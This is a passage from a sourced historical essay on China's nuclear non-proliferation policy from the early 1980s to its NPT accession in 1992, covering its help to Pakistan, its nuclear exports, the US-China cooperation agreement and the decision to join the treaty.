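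Still, the paper is stronger evidence than an accusation from a hostile government, because its finding about China and Pakistan was unwelcome in Washington. The Reagan administration was arming the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and under American law, countries that sought the bomb could lose aid. In July 1983, a few weeks after the paper's date, the administration also opened talks with China on nuclear trade. The public learned of the paper only in March 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported on it on 18 March, nine days after China joined the NPT, and mentioned cooperation with China's nuclear weapons industry.

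By January 1984 Paul Wolfowitz, then the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, was treating the help as established. He wrote in a memorandum that a public statement by Premier Zhao Ziyang was meant to resolve the concern arising from "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan". The memorandum was internal, so he had no need to posture, but he may only have been repeating the analysts' judgment.

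The allegation soon leaked. In June 1984 Leslie Gelb of the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed American officials, that China had given Pakistan information on weapon design, and that Chinese technicians had since been seen at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment plant. The officials may have been trying to influence policy, because the nuclear trade agreement with China was then in dispute. But papers declassified since largely support his report about the weapon design.

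At least one raw intelligence report that Pakistan had built a bomb was evidently premature. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan, with Chinese assistance, had "produced an atomic weapon in early October". State Department officials concluded the following July that Pakistan did not possess a device, and Burr writes that it barely had one in 1987, two years after the claim.

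### What the Chinese said

Chinese officials denied giving any help, though at first they chose their words carefully. In January 1980 Deng told the American defense secretary, Harold Brown, that Beijing opposed Pakistan's nuclear program, and advised the United States not to mention the subject in its talks with Pakistan. In December 1982 the American ambassador in Beijing, Arthur Hummel, reported that Chinese officials said privately they had not helped and would not help any country develop nuclear weapons. When the Americans asked specifically about Pakistan, the officials refused to give "an unequivocal answer".

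The denials later became more direct. When China and Pakistan signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1986, the Chinese told the Americans that the agreement would emphasize that their dealings were peaceful and dispel "irresponsible rumors". On 30 May 1989 a Chinese diplomat denied that China had helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons, and said China had required all its nuclear partners to accept safeguards since joining the IAEA in 1984. The American embassy described further denials in 1991 as routine. After the Libyan find, China's Foreign Ministry announced an investigation, but Burr predicted that Beijing would more likely keep its decisions on Pakistan secret than disclose them.

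The denials are weak evidence against the Libyan documents. Hummel's cable is the most revealing, because diplomats who were willing to deny helping "any country" had no obvious reason to avoid naming Pakistan unless the answer was awkward.

### Why help Pakistan?

The simplest motive was rivalry with India. A nuclear-armed Pakistan would preoccupy a rival on China's southern border while requiring little of China. Chinese officials came close to arguing this openly in 1991, when they told American diplomats that Pakistan's nuclear program was basically "defensive" and a "check" on Indian "hegemonism". Because the remark comes from a declassified embassy report, it is better evidence of motive than most, though it concerns why China tolerated the program rather than why it helped.

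According to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*, China was secretly shipping sensitive nuclear material to India in the summer of 1984, which complicates the idea that it helped Pakistan in order to counter India. If so, China sometimes put commerce ahead of strategy, or its agencies were pursuing different policies. The American embassy had noted in 1982 that China was entering the nuclear export business to earn foreign currency. But money alone is a poor explanation for the help to Pakistan, because nobody sells a bomb design to just any customer. American analysts thought Pakistan might be a special case because of its alliance with China, which went back to 1963.

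The alliance also carried a danger for China. During the India-Pakistan war of 1965, American officials feared that China would join in. In 1971 China stayed out while India defeated Pakistan and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Another such war would have forced Beijing to choose between fighting India and abandoning its closest partner in the region. If Pakistan could deter India by itself, China would not face that choice. This motive is an inference, because no Chinese document records it. In a 1983 study for the State Department, the political scientist Stephen Cohen found Pakistani officers who thought along similar lines, expecting that a small nuclear force would let them "punish an Indian attack so severely" that India would not begin one.

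At a conference that China hosted in November 1992, a few Chinese specialists argued that nuclear deterrence had prevented direct conflict between Washington and Moscow, and asked why "other rival states" should not have the same chance. This was a minority view, but the National Security Archive thinks it may have been close to the thinking of those who had supported aid to Pakistan. Beijing had made a similar argument in the early 1960s, when it claimed that more bombs in the right hands would promote peace.

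Finally, China could learn from Pakistan. Its own enrichment program was lagging, and Khan had designs for European centrifuges. If his account of Hanzhong is right, each side supplied what the other lacked. This motive fits the evidence of exchange better than solidarity with the Third World does. China had turned away Egypt and Libya, which had no comparable technology to offer and no border with India.

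### Was it illegal?

China broke no treaty by helping Pakistan before March 1992, because it had not yet joined the NPT, which forbade such help. Zhao's 1984 statement was a political promise and did not legally bind China.

If China had been a member of the treaty, giving Pakistan either a bomb design or highly enriched uranium for weapons would clearly have breached Article I, even though Pakistan never joined. Supplying the uranium without safeguards would also have breached Article III. Different rules apply to civilian trade. In January 1992 American diplomats objected that China was selling Pakistan a power reactor without requiring safeguards on all of Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Wu Chengjiang of the Foreign Ministry answered that China would place the reactor under safeguards and that the NPT required no more, which was correct under the treaty's text.

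Article I would have barely constrained China in 1968, but from the mid-1970s membership would have meant ending the aid to Pakistan or breaking the treaty in secret. The treaty does not require new members to declare past assistance, so China did not have to account for its earlier aid when it joined in 1992.

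## Why did China accept non-proliferation in the 1980s but not the treaty?

While American analysts were piecing together China's help to Pakistan, Chinese officials began to promise publicly that they would give no such help to anyone. They made most of these promises between 1983 and 1985, during talks with the United States about nuclear power. China wanted American reactors, but American law barred companies from exporting them until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement, which sets the terms of civilian nuclear trade. The Reagan administration would not conclude one until China changed its export policy. China had made the promises by 1985, but the agreement then went unused until 1998.

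### What each side wanted

Deng Xiaoping's economic plan called for output to quadruple in twenty years, and China was already so short of energy that, by one estimate, a fifth of its industrial capacity stood idle. The government wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, about 5 per cent of the country's total capacity. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt 2005), a study for the US Congress, puts the potential orders at $10 billion to $20 billion. French, West German, Japanese and Soviet suppliers were also bidding. But China intended to build its own reactors eventually, and Medeiros writes that only American companies had ever given a customer complete plans and the technology to go with them.

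China also could no longer afford its military nuclear industry, which employed between 100,000 and 150,000 people, nearly all of them on weapons work. The government told the industry to move from 80 per cent military work to 80 per cent civilian. Its plants were secret, dangerous and highly specialized, so its managers needed outside help to run anything commercial.

The agreement also had diplomatic value. In August 1982 the two governments had eased a dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan, and a deal on something as sensitive as nuclear technology would show that relations had recovered. Chinese military officials hoped that it would also lead the United States to loosen its other controls on technology.

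American companies were just as keen, because after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 they had little prospect of building more reactors at home. Westinghouse and General Electric looked to China instead. When Secretary of State George Shultz visited Beijing in February 1983, American businessmen there asked why Washington had refused Westinghouse a licence. Shultz answered sharply that proliferation was a legitimate concern and that he would not dismiss it.

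### Uranium and heavy water for sale

Informal talks had begun in the autumn of 1981, but Washington broke them off in August 1982 because of China's nuclear exports. The Americans worried most about Pakistan, but China had other customers too. Talking points for Secretary of State Alexander Haig's visit to Beijing in June 1981, published by the National Security Archive, included objections to sales of uranium and heavy water to Argentina and South Africa without safeguards. (Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are a good source of plutonium.) Medeiros, relying mainly on surveys by the proliferation specialist Leonard Spector, gives the fullest list of the sales. None of the goods in the table were placed under IAEA safeguards.

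| Buyer | What China sold | Quantity | Probable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Uranium concentrate, uranium hexafluoride, uranium enriched to 20 per cent, heavy water | Not given | A nuclear program with both civilian and military potential |
| Brazil | Uranium enriched to between 3 and 20 per cent | About 200 kg | Military nuclear research |
| South Africa | Low-enriched uranium, uranium hexafluoride, heavy water | 60 metric tons of heavy water; uranium not given | Uranium for the pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba East |
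| India | Heavy water | 130 to 250 metric tons, 1982–87 | Reactors that supplied plutonium for weapons |

The range for India is wide because outsiders were estimating secret sales, and the other figures are probably no firmer.

The list of buyers is good evidence that money drove the trade, because it is hard to think of a political strategy that would have led China to supply both India and South Africa. China was helping to arm Pakistan against India, and it condemned South Africa's government on principle. In August 1981 China's disarmament delegate, Yu Peiwen, told a conference in Geneva that China was "emphatically opposed" to nuclear weapons in the hands of "racists and expansionists such as South Africa and Israel", according to the Wisconsin Project's *China*, a collection of official statements. Two months earlier Haig's briefers had named South Africa as a customer for Chinese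 uranium and heavy water.

The way Chinese firms did business also suggests that profit drove the exports. Individual trading companies negotiated the contracts, often with middlemen acting for the real buyer. The central government hardly reviewed these contracts and set no rule against resale. Some middlemen may never have told the Chinese that the goods were going to Argentina or South Africa. The industry kept the earnings to make up for shrinking state support. Medeiros concludes that, except in Pakistan's case, profit rather than foreign policy explains most of the exports. That seems right, though the government still bears some responsibility for where its heavy water went, because it did not ask. The profit motive also gave Washington something to bargain with, since a better commercial offer could end these sales.

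### IAEA membership and a toast

In December 1982 the American embassy in Beijing recommended offering China more nuclear cooperation to keep it "in close touch with us on nuclear issues". Five rounds of formal talks followed between July 1983 and April 1984. In every round, the American side said it would not bring an agreement into force unless the two countries shared principles on non-proliferation.

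China applied to join the IAEA in September 1983 and became a member on 1 January 1984. When the agency accepted the application in October, Chinese officials announced that China would export nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes, bar buyers from passing them to a third country without its consent, and place all such exports under IAEA safeguards. In 1982, China had refused to promise safeguards. By promising them now, it adopted as policy much of what Article III of the NPT legally requires of exporters.

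The promise did not cover contracts that China had already signed. In a message to Congress in July 1985, published by the Reagan Library (1985), President Reagan wrote that China would require safeguards on its "future nuclear export commitments". Existing contracts could go ahead on the old terms, which may be how heavy water kept reaching India until 1987. China had also signed an agreement with Algeria in February 1983, under which it later built a research reactor there. When the reactor became publicly known in 1991, China's Foreign Ministry argued that China had had no duty to require safeguards because it did not belong to the IAEA when it signed the agreement.

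In China's best-known non-proliferation promise, Premier Zhao Ziyang accepted the treaty's central aim but rejected the treaty itself. "We are critical of the discriminatory Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons," he said in a toast at a White House dinner on 10 January 1984, "but we do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation." He added that China did not engage in proliferation, "nor do we help other countries develop nuclear weapons" (Reagan Library, 1984).

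China announced this change in nuclear policy in a toast, and did so deliberately. According to the National Security Archive, the Chinese had agreed beforehand to make a public statement that would meet American concerns. *People's Daily* printed the pledge, and Wolfowitz later assured Congress that such statements were "not mere toasts tossed off in haste".

Medeiros describes the toast as the first time a senior Chinese official accepted the principle of non-proliferation. But Yu had already said in August 1981, before the talks began, that China did not advocate or encourage proliferation, and Vice Premier Li Peng said much the same in October 1983. Zhao added a public pledge about China's own conduct, which Chinese diplomats had until then given only in private. So Beijing had started to soften its doctrine before any bargain over reactors, and the bargain then produced the public pledge.

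Zhao had spoken in the present tense and left open what China might do later. When the Americans asked, Chinese officials told them privately that they had permanently dropped the Maoist idea that some countries ought to have the bomb.

The remaining obstacle was an American law that required China to get consent before it enriched or reprocessed material from the United States (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel). The Chinese considered this an infringement of their sovereignty. Under a compromise that officials described to the *New York Times*, China accepted the requirement and the United States agreed not to use it to hold back a commercial rival. On 30 April 1984, at the end of his visit to Beijing, Reagan watched officials initial the agreement. It opened the way for American companies to bid for contracts worth billions of dollars, according to the news report *Chinese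 lectured on freedom and God* in Papers Past.

### Kahuta

Reports soon emerged that a delegation of Chinese scientists had visited Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Senator Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, said in May that Chinese technicians were at a suspected weapons facility in Pakistan. The visit appeared to break the pledge Zhao had made months before. Ambassador Hummel asked the Foreign Ministry for an explanation, and the Chinese told him the scientists had gone only to gather information, as part of a long-standing technical exchange. They later said in private that the visitors were low-level officials who would not go again.

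The explanation may well have been true. China still enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an old and inefficient method, and had decided only in 1983 to develop centrifuges like those at Kahuta. American and Canadian officials told Medeiros that the Chinese used their visits to learn how the machines worked. He thinks the Chinese probably shared their own enrichment experience in return, which would have helped Pakistan. Zhao had not defined "help", so it was unclear whether his words ruled out such an exchange. Even Western suppliers did not yet agree on which technologies counted as sensitive.

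The administration withheld the agreement from Congress and asked Beijing for firmer commitments. Chinese officials mostly repeated the pledge to new audiences. Zhao repeated it to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, which then made it a directive to all government agencies, according to Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In September 1984 the minister of nuclear industry, Jiang Xinxiong, told the IAEA's annual conference that China would ask its customers to accept safeguards. In January 1985 Li Peng explicitly extended the pledge to the future, telling the Xinhua news agency that China had no intention, "either at the present or in the future", of helping non-nuclear countries develop nuclear weapons.

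China also changed its terms for nuclear trade. In late 1984 and early 1985 it concluded nuclear cooperation agreements with Brazil and Argentina that put everything it supplied under IAEA safeguards and forbade resale without China's consent. These agreements deserve more weight than the speeches because they made Chinese goods less attractive to any buyer who wanted to avoid inspectors.

### The summary that China would not sign

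The Chinese would not put anything more in writing for the Americans. They argued that Zhao had already given his word, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China Pact Dispute Settled* (1985). So in June 1985 Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, flew to Beijing unannounced. He set down the American understanding of China's promises in a classified "Summary of Discussions" and showed it to the Chinese. The summary reportedly included a promise not to assist Pakistan's weapons program in any way. The Chinese refused to sign it but, according to sources in the US Department of Energy, said it was "consistent with the way they view their policies".

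A source told the newspaper that China had also withdrawn two physicists from a Pakistani enrichment plant. If so, China's contact with Kahuta went beyond a single visit by a delegation.

Because the summary was secret and unsigned, each government could use it as it liked. Officials in Washington spoke of new written assurances, although only the Americans had put anything in writing. The Chinese had the paper kept secret and so avoided a public concession about an ally, the country that mattered most to the Americans. The commitment was thin, and Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts, the agreement's leading opponent in the House, scoffed that the Chinese had merely "nodded their assent". Medeiros found no sign that the Chinese disputed the contents, but they have never publicly acknowledged them.

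This was enough for Reagan. Li Peng and the American energy secretary, John Herrington, signed the cooperation agreement on 23 July 1985, while China's president, Li Xiannian, was visiting Washington. Reagan sent it to Congress the next day.

### What Congress added

Members of Congress found several weak points in the agreement. The United States had asked China to accept IAEA safeguards on whatever American companies supplied, and Adelman reported that the Chinese "adamantly refused". American law did not require these safeguards for a nuclear-weapon state. The agreement instead provided for visits and exchanges of information, with the details to be settled later. Thomas Roberts, the acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had told Reagan in a classified memorandum that he was concerned about the adequacy of some of China's assurances. At Senator John Glenn's request, Congress's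 audit office, the GAO, examined whether the agreement's vague language and undefined terms might cause problems (GAO, 1985).

Members of the House disagreed about how much China's promises were worth. Stephen Solarz, a New York Democrat, pointed out that China could help other countries build bombs with or without American reactors. He asked what the United States would lose by approving an agreement that might draw China into the non-proliferation system. Markey answered that Britain, a nuclear power and America's closest ally, had accepted safeguards in its own agreement. He asked how Washington could demand restraint from Pakistan, India or Libya if China did not have to accept them too. Solarz had the stronger argument about China itself, because it already had the bomb, but Markey had the stronger argument about the precedent the agreement would set.

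Congress approved the agreement, by a voice vote in the Senate and by 307 votes to 112 in the House, but attached conditions. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-183* (1985), no company could export anything under the agreement until the president had certified three things to Congress:

- that the visits and exchanges of information would be effective in keeping American supplies to peaceful uses;
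- that China had provided additional information about its non-proliferation policies and was not violating the section of American law that cuts off nuclear exports to countries that help others towards the bomb;
- that a clause obliging Washington to look favourably on China's requests to reprocess or enrich fuel would not prejudice its decisions.

He also had to report on China's record and then wait until Congress had sat for thirty days. The law declared that the agreement set no precedent, which met part of Markey's objection.

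Reagan signed the resolution on 16 December and said that it would promote "a nonproliferation dialog with China" (Reagan Library, 1985). The agreement took effect two weeks later. But no president made the certification until Bill Clinton did in January 1998, and until then China could not buy reactor parts under the agreement, despite its promises.

### Why the promises stopped short of the treaty

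American negotiators urged China throughout the talks to join the NPT, but they did not make it a condition. Neither did Congress, which required three certifications that do not mention the treaty. China could get the agreement it wanted without joining. That largely explains why it didn't join, but not why joining seemed such a large concession when Chinese leaders were already promising most of what the treaty would require.

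China stayed out of the treaty partly because its officials saw the country as a leader of the Third World rather than as one of the nuclear powers, although it had possessed the bomb for twenty years. In 1982 the leadership had announced an "independent foreign policy", which meant more distance from both superpowers and closer ties with developing countries. Joining the NPT would have publicly placed China among the five recognized nuclear powers, a group it had denounced for two decades.

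Qian Jiadong gave two speeches in Geneva in June 1985 that show the strain in China's position. In the first, he complained about looking only at horizontal proliferation. Two days later, he told the Conference on Disarmament that China "disapproves of nuclear proliferation". Kennedy quoted only the second speech to Congress.

China joined some arms control treaties in the 1980s that had been drafted without it. It joined the Outer Space Treaty in December 1983 and the convention banning biological weapons in November 1984, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's treaty list. The superpowers had led the drafting of both. But neither treaty divides its members into those who may have a weapon and those who may not, as the NPT does, so China's complaint about discrimination did not apply to them. Nobody was offering China a reactor for joining these treaties, which makes it harder to attribute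 the whole change in its policy to the prospect of American reactors.

Medeiros adds a domestic reason. Deng was still consolidating his power in the early 1980s and was pushing through economic reforms that many in the party disliked. Joining a treaty that Mao's government had condemned would have given conservatives another reason to attack him. This is plausible, but Medeiros infers Deng's fear and cites no Chinese document that records it. Zhao's pledge, published in *People's Daily*, had already abandoned a Maoist position without bringing the reformers down. Perhaps a short pledge was easier to defend than formal accession, or perhaps Deng preferred to save his political influence for economic reform.

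The government also had poor control over its own exporters. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry earned money from exports, but it also approved them and handled China's dealings with the IAEA. It kept its own mission in Vienna, separate from the Foreign Ministry's, and did not consult the diplomats about its contracts. The Foreign Ministry had set up a disarmament office only in 1982, and none of its specialists took part in the talks with the Americans. Hardly anyone in Beijing could explain what the treaty would require, let alone enforce it.

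This explains the gap between China's promises and its exports better than it explains China's refusal to join the treaty, since governments often sign treaties they cannot fully enforce. Still, violating a treaty would have been more serious than breaking a promise made in a toast, especially while China was still aiding Pakistan.

The two fullest American studies of these years differ on how much Washington achieved. Medeiros doubts that China would have changed its policy in the early 1980s without American diplomacy. Nichols (1999), an American naval officer, argues in her thesis, *Understanding China's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*, that China weighed the advantages and disadvantages of each commitment. She finds that American pressure worked when Washington asked for something that already suited China's priorities. She also argues that China kept to the letter of its promises and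 felt no obligation to go further.

The events of 1983 to 1985 fit both accounts. Most of the pledges came during the talks, as Medeiros would expect, and China conceded nothing that threatened its ties with Pakistan or compromised its refusal to join the treaty, as Nichols would expect. China's conduct after 1985 is a better test, because by then it could no longer obtain the reactors.

### Further steps, 1986 to early 1989

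In March 1986 Zhao announced that China would conduct no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It had not conducted one since October 1980. The pledge brought China into line with the main rule of the 1963 test ban treaty, which it had once called a fraud, but China did not sign that treaty either. In February 1987 it signed two protocols to the treaty that made the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone, promising not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members or to test in the region.

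In 1984 China was the only nuclear-weapon state without a safeguards arrangement with the IAEA, as Kan and Holt note. In 1985 it offered to open some of its civilian plants to inspectors, an offer that Medeiros describes as cost-free, and in September 1988 it signed a safeguards agreement. China chose which plants to include, and its weapons program remained closed to inspectors. But the agreement partly addressed China's own complaint that inspectors checked weak states and not strong ones. It also let China accept from an international agency, on its own terms, the kind of inspection it had refused when the Americans asked for it.

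The last step was the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which China joined in February 1989. Its members must guard nuclear material against theft during international transport and help one another recover stolen material. Any state with a nuclear industry has reason to want such rules, and they do not restrict its nuclear weapons.

These measures all required little of China, but they are hard to explain as concessions made in exchange for reactors, since Congress had asked for none of them. By 1989, Chinese officials had waited more than three years for a president to certify the agreement, though they may have hoped that a better record would eventually persuade one to do so. More likely, they had begun to find a reputation for restraint useful in its own right, or had come to believe some of what they were saying. Medeiros reports that Chinese help to Pakistan's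 weapons program continued on a smaller scale in the later 1980s, so neither motive was yet strong enough to end it.

Vice Foreign Minister Qian Qichen repeated Zhao's formula in 1987, and Foreign Ministry spokesmen did the same in the first half of 1989. According to the Wisconsin Project, Xinhua reported on 9 May 1989 that China had "repeatedly stated that it abides by the principles of nuclear nonproliferation", though it had not signed the treaty.

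## How did China decide to join between 1989 and 1992?

China joined the treaty less than three years after Xinhua's report of May 1989. Premier Li Peng announced the decision on 10 August 1991, the legislature approved it on 29 December, and China deposited its accession papers in London on 9 March 1992. How Chinese leaders reached the decision is much less clear, because the Chinese archives for these years are closed and the best records of what they said are Japanese.

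### An observer in Geneva

The killings in Beijing in June 1989 brought Western sanctions and a freeze on high-level visits, but China continued its nuclear diplomacy. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect that September. A year later, China sent observers to a conference of the treaty's members for the first time.

The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and they held their fourth review conference in Geneva in August and September 1990. China attended as an observer, which carried little risk because observers had no part in the decisions. During the conference, *People's Daily* ran a Xinhua report whose headline called for the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons, the slogan Beijing had used against the test ban in 1963.

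The 1990 conference ended without a substantive final declaration, although members had agreed on one in 1975 and 1985, according to *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, a chronicle by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Mexico and other non-aligned members wanted a commitment to end all nuclear tests, which the United States would not give. Chinese officials had complained since 1968 that the treaty placed too few obligations on powerful states, and their observers in Geneva could hear member governments make much the same complaint.

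In February 1991 China joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted that treaty, as they had the NPT. China had no seabed weapons to remove, but joining meant that it now rejected fewer of the major nuclear treaties.

### The Algerian reactor

In April 1991 American newspapers reported that China was building a reactor near Ain Oussera, south of Algiers. American intelligence had spotted the site in satellite pictures, and neither China nor Algeria had announced the project. The reactor's heavy-water design made it a good potential source of plutonium, and reports of anti-aircraft missiles nearby added to suspicion about its purpose. Chinese and Algerian officials replied that it was a 15-megawatt research reactor for peaceful use.

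A reactor of that size could produce perhaps 3 to 5 kilograms of plutonium a year, while the IAEA estimates that a first bomb requires about 8 kilograms. Algeria would also have needed a plant to extract the plutonium from the fuel. The reactor was therefore a slow route to a weapon at best, though outsiders could not be sure of its size until inspectors saw it. Algeria promised to accept safeguards on the reactor and signed an agreement with the IAEA in February 1992, a few weeks before China joined the NPT.

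Neither China nor Algeria belonged to the NPT when news of the reactor sale broke. Algeria acceded only in January 1995, according to the American status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty therefore did not require Algeria to open its nuclear plants, or China to insist that it do so. Beijing's defence that it had signed the contract before joining the IAEA was legally sound, but it would not have been available to an NPT party, which could not have supplied the reactor without safeguards, whatever the date of the contract.

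### Iraq, and fewer governments outside

In April 1991, two months after the Gulf War ended, China voted for a UN Security Council resolution that ordered Iraq to give up any material it could use in nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. That summer the inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been enriching uranium in secret. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq for years but had missed the program because it looked only where Iraq said it had nuclear material.

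Chinese officials could have seen Iraq as evidence that the NPT did not work, since the treaty had failed to stop one of its own members from seeking nuclear weapons. They could also have seen a reason to join, because the Security Council was now disarming Iraq and a permanent member that rejected the treaty was in an awkward position to help enforce its aims. No published Chinese document shows which argument mattered more. Medeiros writes that discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, among others, made proliferation a leading concern of other governments. He adds that Chinese leaders had expected American influence to decline and were surprised by American power after the war.

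On 3 June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty. China was then the only one of the five nuclear powers that had neither joined nor promised to, and British officials pointed this out within days. Later in June Reginald Bartholomew, the American under secretary of state for international security affairs, visited Beijing. Getting China to join was a major goal of his trip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, and he said that Washington "very much" wanted it.

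Other countries that had stayed outside the treaty were also joining. The American list, which covers only papers deposited in Washington, records accessions by Albania and Mozambique in September 1990, Zambia in May 1991, Tanzania in June and South Africa on 10 July. Albania had once been China's closest ally in Europe. Tanzania and Zambia were old partners in Africa, and China had built a railway between them. South Africa had bought Chinese uranium without safeguards. Beijing had long presented its refusal to join as a stand taken with the Third World, but by the summer of 1991 some of those governments were joining.

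### Li Peng's announcement

Japan's prime minister, Kaifu Toshiki, arrived in Beijing on 10 August 1991, the first G7 leader to visit since the killings of 1989. A Japanese note of his talk with Li that afternoon records their exchange on the treaty. The note is second-hand, as the foreign ministry's China division wrote it from what the head of the disarmament division said by telephone.

Kaifu said that he would like China to accede. Li replied that his government was already "(effectively) carrying it out", that China's weapons were entirely for self-defence, and that China, unlike some other nuclear powers, had promised never to use its weapons first. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991), he then said, "China has decided in principle to accede to the NPT." He said he would announce this right after the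 meeting. He also asked Japan to urge some of the nuclear powers to declare that they would not use nuclear weapons first, but added that this was "not a condition".

Li evidently had the announcement ready before Kaifu asked. The two sides had reportedly settled it before the visit, according to the Wilson Center's *Kaifu Toshiki's August 1991 Visit to China*, an introduction to translations of the Japanese records. Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's general secretary, told Kaifu that the timing expressed Li's trust in him. Kaifu's request that afternoon was therefore largely a formality. Japan may have pressed the Chinese earlier, and Kaifu's spokesman said that urging governments outside the treaty to join was an important Japanese policy.

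Kaifu also explained Japan's new principles for foreign aid, and Li responded by defending China's military spending and arms exports. Japan confirmed 129.6 billion yen in loans for 22 projects, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Outline) (Confidential)* (1991). Li thanked the Japanese for working to have the Western measures against China lifted. The record doesn't present joining the treaty as a condition for the loans or for Japan's help with the measures.

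Li's announcement made the front page of *People's Daily* the next day. Xinhua quoted him as saying China had decided to join in order to promote the prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. The *Los Angeles Times* pointed out that he did not explain how joining would do that or say when China would join. A Foreign Ministry spokesman stressed there would be no conditions. The White House called the decision "something that we have been seeking for a long time". A letter in British files, apparently Kaifu's account of the trip for John Major, the British prime minister, described China's entry as "unconditional" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Political relations between Hong Kong, Japan and China* (1991)).

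Jiang's remarks suggest that much of the old outlook survived the announcement. When Kaifu asked for help in controlling the arms trade, Jiang answered with the proverb about magistrates and lamps that *People's Daily* had used against the NPT in June 1968. He also defended nuclear weapons more frankly than Chinese diplomats usually did in public, saying that having them "plays an important role in maintaining world peace". He said China would like there to be none, but idealism could not settle practical matters. Japan's ambassador in Beijing, Hashimoto (1991), reported these remarks in *Cable No. 3008 from Ambassador Hashimoto Hiroshi (China)*.

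China was by then asking North Korea to meet the treaty's requirements. North Korea belonged to the NPT but had not accepted the safeguards it required. According to Hashimoto (1991), in *Cable No. 3004 from Ambassador Hashimoto Hiroshi (China)*, Japan's foreign minister, Nakayama Taro, raised reports that the North was building a plant to extract plutonium. His Chinese counterpart, Qian Qichen, called this "a matter of great concern for China as well". Qian said that China had supplied no relevant technology and had discussed the problem with the other permanent members of the Security Council. He also said that China had told Pyongyang that other countries would not accept North Korea's position until it admitted inspectors. Censors have blacked out parts of the exchange, and Qian had reason to tell Japan what it hoped to hear. But he was speaking in confidence, and it was odd for China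 to give such advice while it remained outside the treaty.

### Who decided?

The Chinese government has released no minutes, drafts or memoranda on the decision. The Wilson Center found almost no public Chinese sources on Kaifu's visit apart from state media reports and one entry in Li's published diary. It also found very few reports by other governments. Japan's foreign ministry has released about 460 pages, but its records of the talks are summaries and cover what Chinese leaders told Kaifu after they had already decided.

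These records show that the decision came before 10 August and that Jiang defended it. His support matters because he also chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He told Kaifu that China's policy on arms exports was the Communist Party's policy and not merely Li's opinion. If the party leadership set the rules for arms exports, it very probably also made the decision on the NPT, though Jiang did not say so. It is unknown whether anyone consulted Deng Xiaoping, who did not meet Kaifu and no longer held any formal leadership post.

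Nobody outside Beijing knows who first proposed joining, or whether the French announcement prompted the decision or only hastened it. Bartholomew was still asking in June, so either the leadership had not yet decided or it was keeping quiet. A decision made in the next few weeks would have been quick after 23 years of refusal, but officials could have been preparing one since the Geneva conference. "In principle" may mean only that the leaders had agreed before the legal work began.

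Any opposition would most likely have come from the nuclear industry, which had earned money from exports without safeguards, or from officers who valued China's help to Pakistan. No published document records an objection from either group.

### From August to March

The Soviet collapse can't explain China's decision, because Li announced it nine days before the attempted coup in Moscow began on 19 August, and the Soviet Union didn't cease to exist until December. The fading of the Cold War over the preceding two years might explain it. The collapse could have given Beijing a reason to reconsider, but China went ahead with joining.

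John Major visited Beijing in early September, mainly to sign an agreement on a new airport for Hong Kong. At his press conference on 3 September, he spoke of "China's commitment to accede" as a settled matter, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Press Conference in Peking* (1991). He was more interested in winning Chinese support for a register of arms sales, which he argued could prevent another build-up like the one that had allowed Iraq to invade Kuwait. Chinese leaders were more cautious about the register. Li had warned Kaifu that big countries might use reporting rules to control smaller ones, and that a register would have to show which governments were selling arms to Taiwan.

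The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, approved accession on 29 December 1991. Wan Li, its chairman, presided. The committee rarely rejected the party leadership's proposals, so the vote is poor evidence of how much support the treaty had in Beijing.

France was the last of the five declared nuclear powers to join the treaty, although China was the last to promise to do so. After the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) wrongly reported that until that Sunday China had been the only declared nuclear power not to accept the treaty's terms, and some later histories also call China the last of the five to join. In February 1992 the British government still listed both countries among the states that intended to accede but had not done so, along with several former Soviet republics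 (Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). China became the 144th member in March, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (2019). France deposited its papers that August, according to the UN's treaty record, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

On 9 March, Qian gave a speech at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London. He said that economic reform had not stopped, that foreign investment was rising fast, and that China would import at least $300 billion worth of goods in the next five years. He also said that the end of the Soviet Union would not change China's course, and that Britain and China shared a responsibility for peace as permanent members of the Security Council. *La reforma y apertura de China y las relaciones chino-británicas* (Qian, 1992), the Spanish text of the speech circulated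 by China's embassy in Chile, does not mention the treaty.

### The accession statement

China attached a statement of five numbered paragraphs to its accession papers. In the opening, China says that it "has all along stood for" the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons, and that it is joining partly out of regard for the wishes of the many countries without them. In 1968 Beijing had claimed to be defending the same countries by refusing to join. The statement doesn't mention that refusal or explain what had changed.

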